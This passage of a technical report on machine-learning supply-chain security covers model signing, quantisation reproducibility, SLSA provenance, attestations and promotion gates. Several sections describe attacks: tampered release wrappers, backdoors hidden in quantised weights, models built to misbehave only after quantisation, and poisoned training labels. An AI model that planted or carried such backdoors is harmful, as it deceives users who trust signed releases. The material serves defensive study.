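Arif and colleagues argue that signing the whole release, including the wrapper and metadata, and checking the signature when the model runs would block the attack. This should stop someone who alters another publisher's files, but not a malicious publisher, who could sign the altered release and pass every check made by users who trust that publisher. The attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, so publishing the two files is not enough to trigger it. Simpler versions don't need the key, but they are easier to spot.

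The settings file creates the same risk for fraud-scorer. If run 2208 had signed only the weights, the deployment job would have accepted the change from 0.90 to 0.99. A chatbot's system prompt, like the one someone changed at xAI, must also be in the manifest for the signature to protect it.

### Quantising a model after signing

Even signing every file in a model does not help users who run a converted copy. Many language models are too large for an ordinary computer, so people quantise them, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Using about 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks a model to roughly a quarter of its size. Quantising changes the bytes, so the original signature no longer matches, and the person who does it is often not the model's developer.

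Whoever quantises a signed model can sign the new files, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this signature proves only where the files came from. The signer could add a backdoor while quantising the model and still produce a valid signature. To confirm that the quantised model was converted faithfully from the signed original, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

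Liu and Tsai examined whether published information makes this possible. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything the study's method required. Up to 148 had the original weights and calibration data available, but none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings. This is partly because GGUF has no field for it, and does not mean that the files are impossible to reproduce.

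The researchers then tried to reproduce two files from each of four repositories. Using only each model's description page, they reproduced one of the eight files. They reproduced seven on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, once they also knew the precision chosen for each part of the model and whether the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition into one operation. Merging them means rounding once instead of twice, and this tiny difference can change the stored weights. Turning merging off removed most of the differences between processor types, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

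A close match between two models' weights does not rule out tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could make almost two million small, randomly placed changes without exceeding the differences between legitimate conversions. Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small changes to the numbers for a single word. None of their statistical checks detected the changes, but an exact comparison of digests would have.

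Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model is safe. An attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until someone quantises it. The developer's signature would be valid and nobody would have tampered with the conversion, but the quantised model would still be harmful.

A company that controls its own pipeline can avoid most of these difficulties. If the payments company quantises version 41 to score payments faster, the result has a new digest and counts as an unvetted model. The pipeline should therefore quantise first, then test and sign the files that production will load.

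### The cost of hashing large models

To check a signature, a computer has to read every byte of the model and recompute the digests. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that this takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU for GPT2-XL, a language model of about 8.6 GB, depending on the hashing method. At the slowest rate, a 100 GB model would take about five minutes and a 1 TB model about 50 minutes. A fraud model of a few hundred megabytes would take about a second, so saving time is a poor reason for the payments company to skip the check.

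*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) similarly estimates that SHA-256 on a CPU takes several minutes for 100 GB and tens of minutes for models close to 1 TB. It also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which implies a speed several times higher, so these numbers are rough guides at best.

Graphics processors (GPUs) can hash models faster than CPUs. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, divides a model into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the digests in a tree like the one in a transparency log. They ran it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and compared it with ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD Ryzen Threadripper PRO 5995WX. Their fastest design was generally 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the highest figure for GPT2-XL using SHA3. The gain with SHA-256 was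 smaller, up to about 30 times, because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for it. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, the SHA-256 gain reached 52 times for GPT2-XL.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of a GPU. The CPU hashed each model as one stream, whereas OMS allows separate digests for each file and for parts of large files, so a CPU could also split the work between its cores. GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, is tiny by current standards.

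Spoczynski and Melara of Intel describe a GPU system for larger models that they say cuts the check for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The check can't take less time than copying the model to the GPU, which would be about three seconds for 100 GB at the 32 GB per second they give for a modern connection between main memory and a GPU. Their system would also make tampering harder. If the CPU checks a model and then copies it to the GPU, an intruder could alter the model in between, and checking it on the GPU closes most of that gap.

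### Who signs models now

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major model hub to provide verifiable signatures at scale. The commitment covers NVIDIA's own models, so other publishers' models in the catalogue may be unsigned.

OpenSSF lists Kaggle alongside NGC as a hub that has integrated OMS, but it describes only an experiment and a prototype and gives no count of signed models. Neither OpenSSF nor CoSAI reports how many users check signatures after downloading a model. That number matters as much as the number of signed models, because a signature cannot stop a bad release unless someone checks it.

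There is less evidence of signing on Hugging Face. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that nothing on Hugging Face or Kaggle indicated whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers meant to produce. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered Hugging Face, but it predates OMS, so it cannot show how many models use the format today. Arif and colleagues (2026) wrote that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign whole releases. The researchers also uploaded an application containing their altered wrapper to Hugging Face, and it triggered no security warning.

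## What build provenance adds, and the SLSA levels

A signature on fraud-scorer's files identifies the signer but does not show which code, data or machine produced them. To check that version 41 came from an approved run, the payments company needs provenance, a record of where and how a system produced an artefact and which inputs it used. The company also needs to know how easily someone could forge that record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an open specification that defines a format for provenance and grades how far users can trust it. Google (2023) made an early case for applying SLSA provenance to models as well as to ordinary software.

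### The parts of an attestation

With an ordinary signature, the signer and the person checking it must agree in advance on what it means. A signature on version 41 might mean "our pipeline built this" or "this passed its tests", and SLSA notes that a company would need a separate key for each meaning. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact that includes its meaning in the signed text, so one key can sign many kinds of claim.

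SLSA recommends the format used by in-toto, an open-source framework for recording and checking the steps of a software supply chain. The outer layer of an in-toto attestation is an envelope, which holds a statement and a signature over it. The signature identifies who made the statement. The statement has three main fields:

- The subject lists the artefacts that the statement describes, each with a digest. For version 41's weights, the digest begins 7d1e.
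- The predicate type names the kind of claim, such as provenance or a test report.
- The predicate contains the claim itself, in the layout that its type requires.

The digest in the subject ties the claim to one exact file, as in a signed manifest, and the predicate type distinguishes different kinds of claim about that file. For example, run 2208 could produce two attestations for the weights 7d1e, one describing how it trained them and one reporting that they passed a malware scan. A program that ignored the type might read "passed" in the scan report and conclude that the model had passed its fraud tests.

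In-toto leaves the contents of the predicate open. SLSA specifies what a provenance predicate has to contain.

### A provenance record for version 41

A shortened record for version 41 might look like this, with the digests cut to their first characters and plain names in place of the full addresses that the format uses:

```
subject
  weights                  sha256 7d1e…
  input list               sha256 30ab…
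  settings                 sha256 94f2…
predicateType              SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate
  buildDefinition
    buildType              company CI workflow
    externalParameters
      repository           fraud-scorer
      branch               main
      workflow             release
    resolvedDependencies
      source code          commit 4be19c…
      prepared data        sha256 a60f…
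      container image      sha256 52d8…
  runDetails
    builder id             company CI service
    invocationId           2208
```

The external parameters are values that someone outside the build platform can set, such as the repository and branch. The build platform is the service that executes runs and issues their provenance, here the CI service. SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, so whoever checks the record has to compare each one with an expected value. A release built from a lookalike repository, as in LiteLLM's second compromise, can have a genuine record and still fail this comparison. The full format can also include internal parameters, which the platform sets. They help with debugging and don't need verification.

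The dependencies are the artefacts that the run fetched. The branch name "main" points to a new commit after every merge, so the record also gives the exact commit. The digests identify the exact data and container image. Even at its highest Build level, SLSA requires only a best effort to make the list of dependencies complete, so the run may have used a file that isn't listed.

The builder ID identifies the platform and everything a user has to trust about it, including its hardware and staff. SLSA requires users to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so they must reject a record that names the company's CI service but carries another platform's signature.

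The invocation ID leads to the log of run 2208 and, unlike an MLflow tag, has the signature's protection against later edits.

The platform does not have to confirm the output digests in the subject. SLSA lets the run's own steps report them, because any run could produce any file by copying it. The record therefore shows that run 2208 listed the file 7d1e as its output, but not that it trained those weights. A release workflow that downloaded finished weights from a storage bucket and repackaged them would get an equally valid record. To rule this out, an investigator has to read the workflow at commit 4be19c and check that it trains a model.

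### What each Build level requires

SLSA released version 1.2 in November 2025. SLSA's *Tracks*, a working draft of later additions, still named it as the current version in mid-November 2026. The specification has two finished tracks. The Build Track covers how a platform turns inputs into artefacts, and the Source Track covers how people change the code. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above Level 0, which has no requirements:

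| Build level | Main requirement | What it takes to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Very little, such as editing a file |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the steps that users define | Exploiting a weakness that is beyond most attackers |

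Level 1 mainly catches mistakes. If someone accidentally released fraud-scorer from a commit that was never merged, the record would show it. But a dishonest data scientist could train a model on a laptop and write a record that names run 2208, because Level 1 does not require a signature.

That record would fail at Level 2, because the data scientist could not produce the platform's signature. No one could alter a genuine record afterwards without invalidating the signature either. Provenance is most vulnerable during the run. The platform must have some control that stops users from tampering with provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. If the platform kept its signing key on the machine that trains fraud-scorer, malicious code in a Python package could copy the key and sign a record naming any commit. Under SLSA, Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such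 as employees who might be fired.

Level 3 closes this gap by keeping the key out of reach of the training code. The platform must also generate or verify every field except the output digests, and list all external parameters. Keyless signing alone does not reach this level. If run 2208 requests its certificate from inside the training job, any code in that job can use the same identity token to sign a false statement.

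Level 3 also protects runs from each other. On a shared machine, a malicious run could leave behind an altered training library for the next run to load, so the platform has to give every run a fresh environment. It must also prevent one run from planting false entries in a cache that another run uses. Machine-learning pipelines often cache prepared data to avoid repeating slow work, and an attacker who can write to that cache could alter the data the next run loads.

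An artefact's Build level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. A Level 3 run that installed the malicious version of Trivy would still be Level 3, and its provenance would be genuine. SLSA recommends checking the provenance of each tool as well, but an incomplete dependency list limits how far this is possible.

Users also have to trust the platform's administrators, who may be able to log in to a machine during a run. The operator can assess the platform's level itself or hire an outside auditor, so a "Level 3" label might be based only on the operator's own assessment.

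### What the Source Track adds

The Build record shows that version 41 came from commit 4be19c, but not that a colleague reviewed the commit. Early drafts of SLSA covered source code, version 1.0 dropped it, and version 1.2 brought it back as a separate track with four levels:

1. The organisation keeps its code in a version control system.
2. The system preserves the full history of each branch and issues evidence of who made each change, when, and under which controls.
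3. The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules for protected branches and records that it did so.
4. Two trusted people have to agree to every change to a protected branch.

At Level 2, nobody may move or delete a release tag. This control would have blocked the tag changes in the Trivy attack unless the attackers could also switch it off.

At Level 4, approval applies to the final version of a change. If the author of commit 4be19c had edited the code after the review, the colleague would have had to approve it again. The evidence also has to account for any gap in enforcement. If an administrator turns off the review rule, adds a change and turns the rule back on, the organisation can claim enforcement only from a new starting point after the gap, under SLSA's continuity requirement.

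SLSA's requirements let an organisation exempt a trusted program from two-person review indefinitely, but its list of threats recommends reviewing changes made by programs like anyone else's. If a program updates fraud-scorer's training settings every night, the payments company would do well to follow the stricter advice.

Two-person review fails if the reviewer approves without reading, misses a well-disguised flaw or is helping the attacker. SLSA states that it does not address these cases. It also leaves it to the organisation to ensure that no one person controls two reviewers' accounts.

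The Source Track covers material that people write or review directly. Fraud-scorer's training data, a year of card payments, doesn't fit that description, so even a Level 4 repository offers no assurance about it.

### How Tekton Chains signs a training task

Tekton is an open-source system that runs each pipeline task in containers. Tekton Chains is a companion program that watches for finished tasks and signs records of them from outside. If the payments company used it for fraud-scorer, the process would go roughly like this:

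1. The training task runs in its own container, uploads the weights, and reports their address and digest to Tekton.
2. Tekton marks the task as finished and keeps a record of its parameters, container images and reported results.
3. Chains reads this record and turns it into an in-toto attestation.
4. Chains signs the attestation with a key that it keeps outside the training container, then stores the result, for example beside the model in a registry.

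*Demo 3*, a demonstration of storing models in container registries, applies this to a small Python script that loads data, trains a model, measures its accuracy and uploads it to a registry. Chains signs and attests the upload, and a user verifies both with the public key. The demonstration shows that a team can add signing to a pipeline with little new tooling. However, this approach is much harder to apply to a model that takes weeks to train on a separate cluster than to a short script that trains within one task.

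A malicious training script could not easily alter an attestation that Chains writes, because the script never handles the signing key. It could still report a false output digest, which SLSA permits. It could also download a file without declaring it, and the file would be missing from the list of dependencies because Chains relies on what Tekton records.

Witness, another open-source tool in the in-toto project, runs inside the job. It wraps the build command and records which files went in, which command ran and which files came out. Help Net Security's *Witness* (2026) describes a tutorial in which the tool exports provenance to meet a Level 1 requirement. Running inside the job can let Witness record more detail than an outside observer could, but the record deserves less trust because code that takes over the job could interfere with Witness. A company could use Witness to record the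 details of the training command and Chains to confirm which task ran.

Chains would produce an attestation for each task in fraud-scorer's pipeline, and digests link these attestations. The data task lists a60f as its output, and the training task lists it as an input. The training task lists 7d1e as its output, which the evaluation task reads. If someone replaced the prepared data between the data and training tasks, the output and input digests would differ. In-toto also lets a company check that only the expected parties carried out these tasks, and in the right order (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, *Atlas*, 2025).

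### Training data that will not stay fixed

A commit identifies the exact version of fraud-scorer's code, but the same database query can return different records on different days because new payments arrive and investigators change the labels on old ones as cases close. The payments company therefore saves the prepared data as files and records their digest. A company with hundreds of terabytes of images or web pages may not be able to keep a full copy for every run. It might record only a list of addresses, and the contents at those addresses can change.

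Version control for data helps with part of this. LakeFS, for example, lets a team refer to a particular version of a dataset much as it would a commit. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that LakeFS suits a company's own pipelines but does not let outside users of the data verify its origin. Even with good versioning, a company may be unable to retrain a model on the same data if it has had to delete customers' records for legal reasons. The old digest would still identify the original dataset, but nobody could rebuild it.

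Experiment trackers already hold much of the information that provenance needs. Spoczynski and colleagues note that they typically store it without authentication, which makes it poor evidence when someone might have altered it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose signing this information as in-toto predicates tied to the model's digest. They list six kinds of claim about a training run:

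- the datasets, with their versions and the method of sampling from them
- the training code and its configuration
- the software packages and container image
- the training settings, including the random seeds
- the type of accelerator and the versions of its software
- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the output digests

Tan and colleagues argue that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook the history of training data. SLSA's format can hold a data digest, as the record for version 41 does, but nothing in SLSA requires a training team to include one. Their proposal is a position paper with a plan for testing, so it does not yet show how well the approach works.

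*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests adding the datasets' digests to a transparency log before training starts. If the payments company logged digest a60f at midnight and began training at 1 a.m., nobody could later change the entry to hide a bad dataset. The log would not stop someone from recording one dataset and training on another.

Pipelines can also leave an input out of their records by accident. Suppose fraud-scorer's training script reads a table of exchange rates that nobody listed as a dependency. If the table changes, the pipeline detects no change in its recorded inputs and reuses last week's test report. Signing the list of inputs would not prevent this, because the table would still be missing from it. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) warns that dependency information is often wrong, and that a missed dependency can lead to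 an approval based on the results of a different computation.

### Training outside the build platform

At many companies, the CI service sends training jobs to a separate GPU cluster, waits hours or weeks, and collects the weights. SLSA Build Level 3 permits this because its isolation rule does not prevent a run from calling a remote service outside the platform's trust boundary. If the platform alone writes the provenance and the cluster only runs the job, SLSA places no requirements on the cluster. A Level 3 record could then correctly identify the commit and the returned weights without protecting the training itself.

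People are also more likely to intervene in a long job. An engineer may log in to change a setting, or restart training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of partly trained weights). If the build platform allows such remote access, Level 3 requires the platform to record every interaction as an external parameter. The checkpoint should be listed as a dependency, but again the list only has to be complete on a best-effort basis. An intruder who altered an unlisted checkpoint could influence the final model without changing anything in the record.

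Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, tries to extend the evidence to the training machine. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from other software, including software the machine's operator controls. The hardware measures the program when it starts and signs the measurement, so someone elsewhere can compare the measurement with the expected value before trusting the results. This addresses the risk that a cloud provider runs different training code or skips expensive steps to save money.

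Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models to new tasks. One used BERT, a language model, and the other used a model that ranks search results. Both are small next to today's leading models. They cite earlier work on Intel processors in which protected hardware slowed models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. That figure may not hold for training spread across thousands of GPUs. They also assume that the hardware has no known flaws, and they leave physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour out of scope.

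Another approach, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, is for an auditor who doubts a trainer's work to train the same model again. Both sides take digests of the weights at regular points during training and store them in a tree, which they then search for the first digest that differs. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so searching 1,000 saved points takes about ten comparisons.

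Honest training runs can also produce different weights. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these small differences grow as training continues. The trainer therefore gives the auditor the random seeds and a log of rounding decisions, so that repeating an honest run produces identical weights. The auditor still has to pay for a second training run. That might be reasonable for fraud-scorer, which trains overnight, but few people could afford to check a leading language model this way.

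Cryptographic proofs could spare the auditor that work. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines such proofs with data provenance. The provenance establishes which datasets a trainer was allowed to use, and the proof shows which data batches and updates were actually used. This would catch a trainer who logs one dataset and uses another. Existing systems of this kind can handle fine-tuning or running a model, but not large-scale training.

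Standards bodies have started work on these gaps. SLSA's draft Build Environment Track would check the software on a build machine at startup and, at its third level, rely on measurements by the hardware. In March, OpenSSF (2026) announced new groups on model lifecycle provenance and GPU-based model integrity, and said that SLSA had reached "Graduated" status, which recognises the project's maturity. However, SLSA was designed around ordinary software builds, and the additions that would help most with training are still drafts.

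### Notebooks and borrowed weights

Data scientists often develop models in notebooks, documents that mix text with blocks of code. A user can run the blocks in any order, or change one and rerun it while earlier results stay in memory, so the saved notebook may not match the steps that produced the model. Even Build Level 1 requires a consistent process, and at Level 3 every remote interaction with the session would have to appear in the provenance.

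The practical answer is to keep notebook models out of production. A data scientist can experiment in a notebook, move the useful code into the repository and let the release pipeline train a new model from it. This fits MLflow's preferred approach of moving training code between environments. It requires an extra training run, which is a small burden for a model like fraud-scorer.

Suppose the payments company fine-tunes a language model from a public site so that a later version of fraud-scorer can read merchants' descriptions of what they sell. The company can list the downloaded weights and their digest as a dependency, and its fine-tuning run can meet Build Level 3, but the provenance would not reliably show how the original developer trained those weights. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a single signature is inadequate when several organisations contribute to a model, because users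 need to trace each one's part.

SLSA's draft Dependency Track focuses on how an organisation brings in outside software. At the first level, the organisation records each dependency's identity. At the second, it sends dependencies through a controlled route, verifies their identity and signs the record. At the third, it makes that route hard to bypass, records the result of checking the supplier's own provenance and protects the signing system from the dependency's code. The payments company could apply the same idea to model weights. If a model had no published provenance, the company would at least have a record that it was missing.

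A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, can fill in other details. Two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for models and datasets. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks each item as declared, inferred or unresolved, so that a supplier's claim isn't mistaken for an observed fact. Official guidance is less advanced. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a new list of minimum contents for software bills of materials. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports that the list adds no fields specific to AI and refers readers to guidance that the G7 countries published in May. It does add a field for a digital signature, but it doesn't cover how to check whether a bill of materials is accurate.

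### True records of harmful models

Provenance can be complete, genuine and accurate for a model that nobody should use. Suppose an attacker gains access to the payments database a month before run 2208 and relabels fraudulent payments at one merchant as legitimate. The data job reads the altered records and saves files with the digest a60f. The training job uses exactly those files, at a reviewed commit, on a Level 3 platform. Every field in the provenance record is true, but the model has been trained to classify fraud at that merchant as legitimate.

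The evaluation job might not detect the false labels, because it tests the model on payments held out from the same database, which carry the same false labels. A model that gives the merchant's fraudulent payments a low score would appear to be right. The company could catch this with test cases from a separate source, such as fraud reports that the attacker could not edit, but it could not tell from provenance alone that it needed them.

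A backdoor is even harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual combination of payment amount and merchant code. The model can score every ordinary payment correctly, so standard tests may never activate the backdoor. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors and that static analysis, which inspects files without running them, cannot fully detect backdoors either. If the backdoor came with borrowed weights, the fine-tuning record would correctly list those weights by digest but would not reveal the backdoor.

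More detailed records do not remove this limit. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* recommends signed records of datasets and processing steps partly as a defence against poisoning and backdoors. These records would expose a dataset swapped after approval, but not poisoning already present in the approved dataset, because a digest identifies data without assessing its quality. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* is more careful, accepting signed provenance as evidence of how an artefact was built but not as automatic proof that the system is safe or that a person had authority to approve it.

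Provenance becomes more useful once someone discovers the problem. If investigators find the false labels in file a60f, the payments company can search its records for every model that used that file and any later model that started from their weights. It can then withdraw the affected versions and retrain them on corrected data. Without those records, it would have to treat every version trained since the intrusion as suspect.

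## Checking evidence before promotion

Investigators can use provenance to decide which models to withdraw, but by then those models may have been scoring payments for weeks. The same records are more useful before a model goes live. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* points out, however, that provenance does nothing unless somebody inspects it. A promotion gate inspects it and allows, holds or blocks the promotion according to the evidence.

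Suppose the payments company adds a gate between the reviewer's decision and the registry. The reviewer signs an approval, and the gate changes the registry if the evidence passes its checks. The security team runs the gate under its own role, and no other role can approve a version of fraud-scorer for production or move the alias that the servers follow. Otherwise, anyone able to move the alias could skip the gate.

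### The checks in order

When the reviewer asks to promote version 41, the gate works through six steps:

1. **Recompute the digests.** The gate reads the release files from storage and computes their digests itself. It does not copy them from the registry, where someone may have edited them. The weights come out as 7d1e, and from here on the gate ignores evidence about any other file.
2. **Verify the signatures.** The gate checks the signatures on the manifest, the provenance, the test report and the approval. It does this before using their contents, because anyone could have written an unsigned report.
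3. **Match the signer, build platform and source to an allowed list.** For fraud-scorer, the list names the release workflow, the company's CI service, and the main branch of one repository, spelled exactly.
4. **Check the test results and their age.** Every required test must have a passing result for 7d1e that is no more than 14 days old.
5. **Check the approver.** The reviewer must have held the right role at the time, approved these digests after the tests finished, and not written commit 4be19c.
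6. **Decide.** The gate allows the promotion if every check succeeds. It holds the promotion if evidence is missing or out of date, because somebody may be able to supply it. It blocks the promotion if the evidence points to a problem, such as a failed test, a wrong digest or an unlisted repository.

The fourth step needs care when one test has several results. Suppose version 41 fails a fraud test on Monday and passes it on Tuesday with a different random sample of payments. If the gate needs only one pass, a team could rerun a noisy test until it succeeds. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, which describes a design for gates in software and hardware engineering, calls this the "any-pass" anti-pattern. Its design rejects a claim if any of the supporting evidence shows a failure. The payments company would also need a rule for retiring a failed result when the test itself was faulty,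 with a named person responsible.

The same design limits what each source of evidence can establish. The gate accepts a malware scanner's report that it found no malware, but rejects a statement from the scanner that a person approved the model, even with a valid signature. After each decision, the gate saves a receipt listing the digest, the version of the rules, the evidence it accepted and rejected, and any exceptions.

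### Why "some valid signature exists" is too weak

A simpler gate that promoted any model with a valid signature would accept the outdated version 38, a model that an intruder signed with their own key, or a test report that the fraud-scorer team signed itself when the rules required an independent tester.

SLSA recommends two rounds of checking. The first checks whether the provenance applies to this artefact and how far to trust it. For this, the gate keeps a list that pairs each recognised key and builder with the highest Build level the company accepts from them, so a platform that advertises Level 3 may count only as Level 2. The second round compares the provenance's contents with the expected builder, official source repository, build type and external parameters. The gate should reject provenance that contains an unrecognised parameter.

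The expected values can be taken from the first release, with an alert when a later one differs. This is easy to set up but treats a compromised first release as normal. Alternatively, the producer can declare the values through an authenticated channel. SLSA suggests requiring two people to agree to any change, because an attacker who can edit the expected values doesn't need to forge anything. An attacker with two engineers' tokens, as in LiteLLM's October compromise, could still get past that rule.

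SLSA recommends relying on an explicit statement about each artefact rather than a conclusion drawn from the platform's settings, because permissions are hard to set correctly and harder to keep correct. This applies even when only the CI service has permission to write to the registry, which teams sometimes give as a reason to skip these comparisons.

### A gate for models from outside

Fraud-scorer comes from the company's own pipeline, so missing provenance suggests that something went wrong, but models from public sites often have no provenance. Tan and colleagues designed their attestation-aware promotion gate, published in March 2026, for this problem. It checks language models, datasets and packages before they enter training or fine-tuning and before deployment.

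The gate reads claims about how the developer trained the artefact and how to use it safely. The claims about safe use cover the file format, any custom code inside, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. The gate enforces rules on formats and safe loading, verifies whatever signatures and provenance exist, and scans the files without running them. A company that already has runtime monitoring tools can add findings from those tools. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact and records the reasons.

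Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a partly trained model from a public site. The model has no identified signer, and its format can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would fix the problem, such as converting it to a permitted format or supplying provenance. If the team then loads the model in an isolated environment and sees it try to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model.

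This design has an evaluation plan but no results yet. The researchers intend to test the gate on a reproduction of an attack on the machine-learning library PyTorch, on malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and on models with backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that raises alarms about nearly everything could score well on that measure, so the planned tests on clean artefacts will matter as much.

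### Nine manipulations against three gates

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, which Atanu Mukhopadhyay and Shravya Reddy Nalla published in October 2026, does report results. It addresses a practical difficulty in the fourth step. Running every test after every change takes a lot of resources, so teams reuse earlier results when they believe nothing relevant has changed. A planner program selects which tests to run again, and the gate must then check whether the old results still apply.

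Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built three gates. One relies on the planner and releases a model when every test the planner scheduled has passed, much as many CI systems promote a build when all the jobs are green. A signature-only gate requires a signed, passing record for each mandatory test and checks that the release names the current rules, but it does not check who signed a record or which files it describes. The full gate works out the mandatory tests for itself and ignores the planner. It accepts a record only if all of the following hold:

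- a signer authorised for that particular test signed it
- it follows the current rules for that test
- it describes the same intended use and deployment setting
- the digests of all the declared inputs match the release
- it has not expired
- the result is a pass

The researchers started from a release with complete evidence and applied one manipulation or fault at a time:

| Manipulation or fault | Planner-based gate | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
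|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skips a fairness test after the data changed | Released | Released | Held |
| Evidence comes from a different deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone edits a failed privacy result to "pass" after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signs its own robustness result | Released | Released | Held |
| Evidence has expired | Held | Released | Held |
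| The rules changed after testing | Released | Held | Held |
| A high-risk system claims to be low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
| A mandatory test never ran | Released | Held | Held |
| An undeclared input to the fairness test changed | Released | Released | Released |

The planner-based gate held one of the nine, the signature-only gate three and the full gate eight. The planner-based gate succeeded only because the planner detected an expired result and reran the test, which then failed. The full gate also released two legitimate candidates and held one that had genuinely failed a test, so its score did not come from refusing everything.

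The researchers chose the nine scenarios and built the gate to check for most of them, so the result of eight out of nine does not estimate how many real attacks the gate would stop. They also assumed that authorised signers report honestly and keep their keys safe, which was not true of LiteLLM's release pipeline in October. The comparison still shows how much a signature check leaves out.

In the ninth scenario, someone changes the definition of the groups of people that the fairness test compares. Nobody had declared this definition as an input, so the scenario resembles the unlisted table of exchange rates in fraud-scorer's training script. The old result still matches every declared input, so all three gates accept it.

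For a test *k*, let *D*(*k*) be its declared inputs and *D*\*(*k*) be everything that could change its result. Reusing the result is safe only if *D*\*(*k*) ⊆ *D*(*k*), meaning that everything that could change the result has been declared. The gate can compare digests for everything in *D*(*k*), but it cannot detect what else belongs in *D*\*(*k*).

### How often pipelines reuse stale results

To see how often real declarations are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control (DVC). DVC is an open-source tool that lists the inputs of each pipeline stage and reruns a stage only when its definition or one of those inputs changes. They analysed the code to find which unlisted files each stage loads, then looked for commits where DVC would have reused a result even though one of those files had changed.

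DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage executions but reused at least one stale result in 3.3% of commits. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. Stale results were most common in evaluation stages, which produce the test results a gate reads. In those stages, 4.9% of reused results were stale, compared with 2.8% in training stages. When the researchers ran their full gate over the same histories (up to 400 commits per project), it released all 1,237 commits in which the replay had found stale reuse.

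Many of these changes were harmless, such as a new helper function that the stage never called. In a manual check of 40 sampled cases, 36 involved a real undeclared input and 14 involved a change that could plausibly have altered the output. That suggests about 1.2% of commits reused a result that may have been wrong. There is little direct confirmation, because the researchers tried to rerun another 40 cases and only three gave a usable comparison. The output had changed in one of those three.

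One affected pipeline produces official property valuations for Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, its maintainers corrected a line in the script that computes how accurate and fair the valuations are. The script was not among the declared inputs, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. In the replay, stale reuse occurred in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the declared inputs, and in none of the 141 commits after that.

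The researchers' fix automates what the Cook County maintainers did by hand. A program finds every local file that each stage's code imports, directly or through other files, and adds it to the stage's declared inputs. This cut stale reuse from 3.3% of commits to 0.4%, while the share of stage executions that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%.

Those figures leave out changes to software packages and container settings. When the researchers included these changes, stale reuse affected 13.2% of commits under DVC's rule and 10.5% with the imports added. Rerunning every Python stage whenever a package or container settings file changed reduced the figure to 0.4%, but required running 26.2% of stage executions. The extra runs seem worthwhile for fraud-scorer, where a new version of a numerical library could shift scores slightly.

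All these rates come from public projects, many of them coursework or personal experiments, and most commits are not releases. A bank's pipelines may declare their inputs more carefully. However, the rates are probably too low for the projects studied, because the analysis missed files that a program finds only while running.

A company can also look for missing declarations by rerunning a random share of the reused tests and comparing the results. If it reruns a fraction ρ of them, a faulty declaration that matters in *n* releases escapes notice with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With ρ = 0.1 and *n* = 20:

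(1 − 0.1)²⁰ = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So a company that reruns a tenth of its reused tests has about a 12% chance of missing the fault through 20 affected releases, and the chance drops below 5% only after 29. The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes the fault. If only 35% of the changes alter the result, as in the manual check, the chance of detection in each release falls to 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035, and the chance of missing the fault through 20 releases rises to 0.965²⁰, or about 49%.

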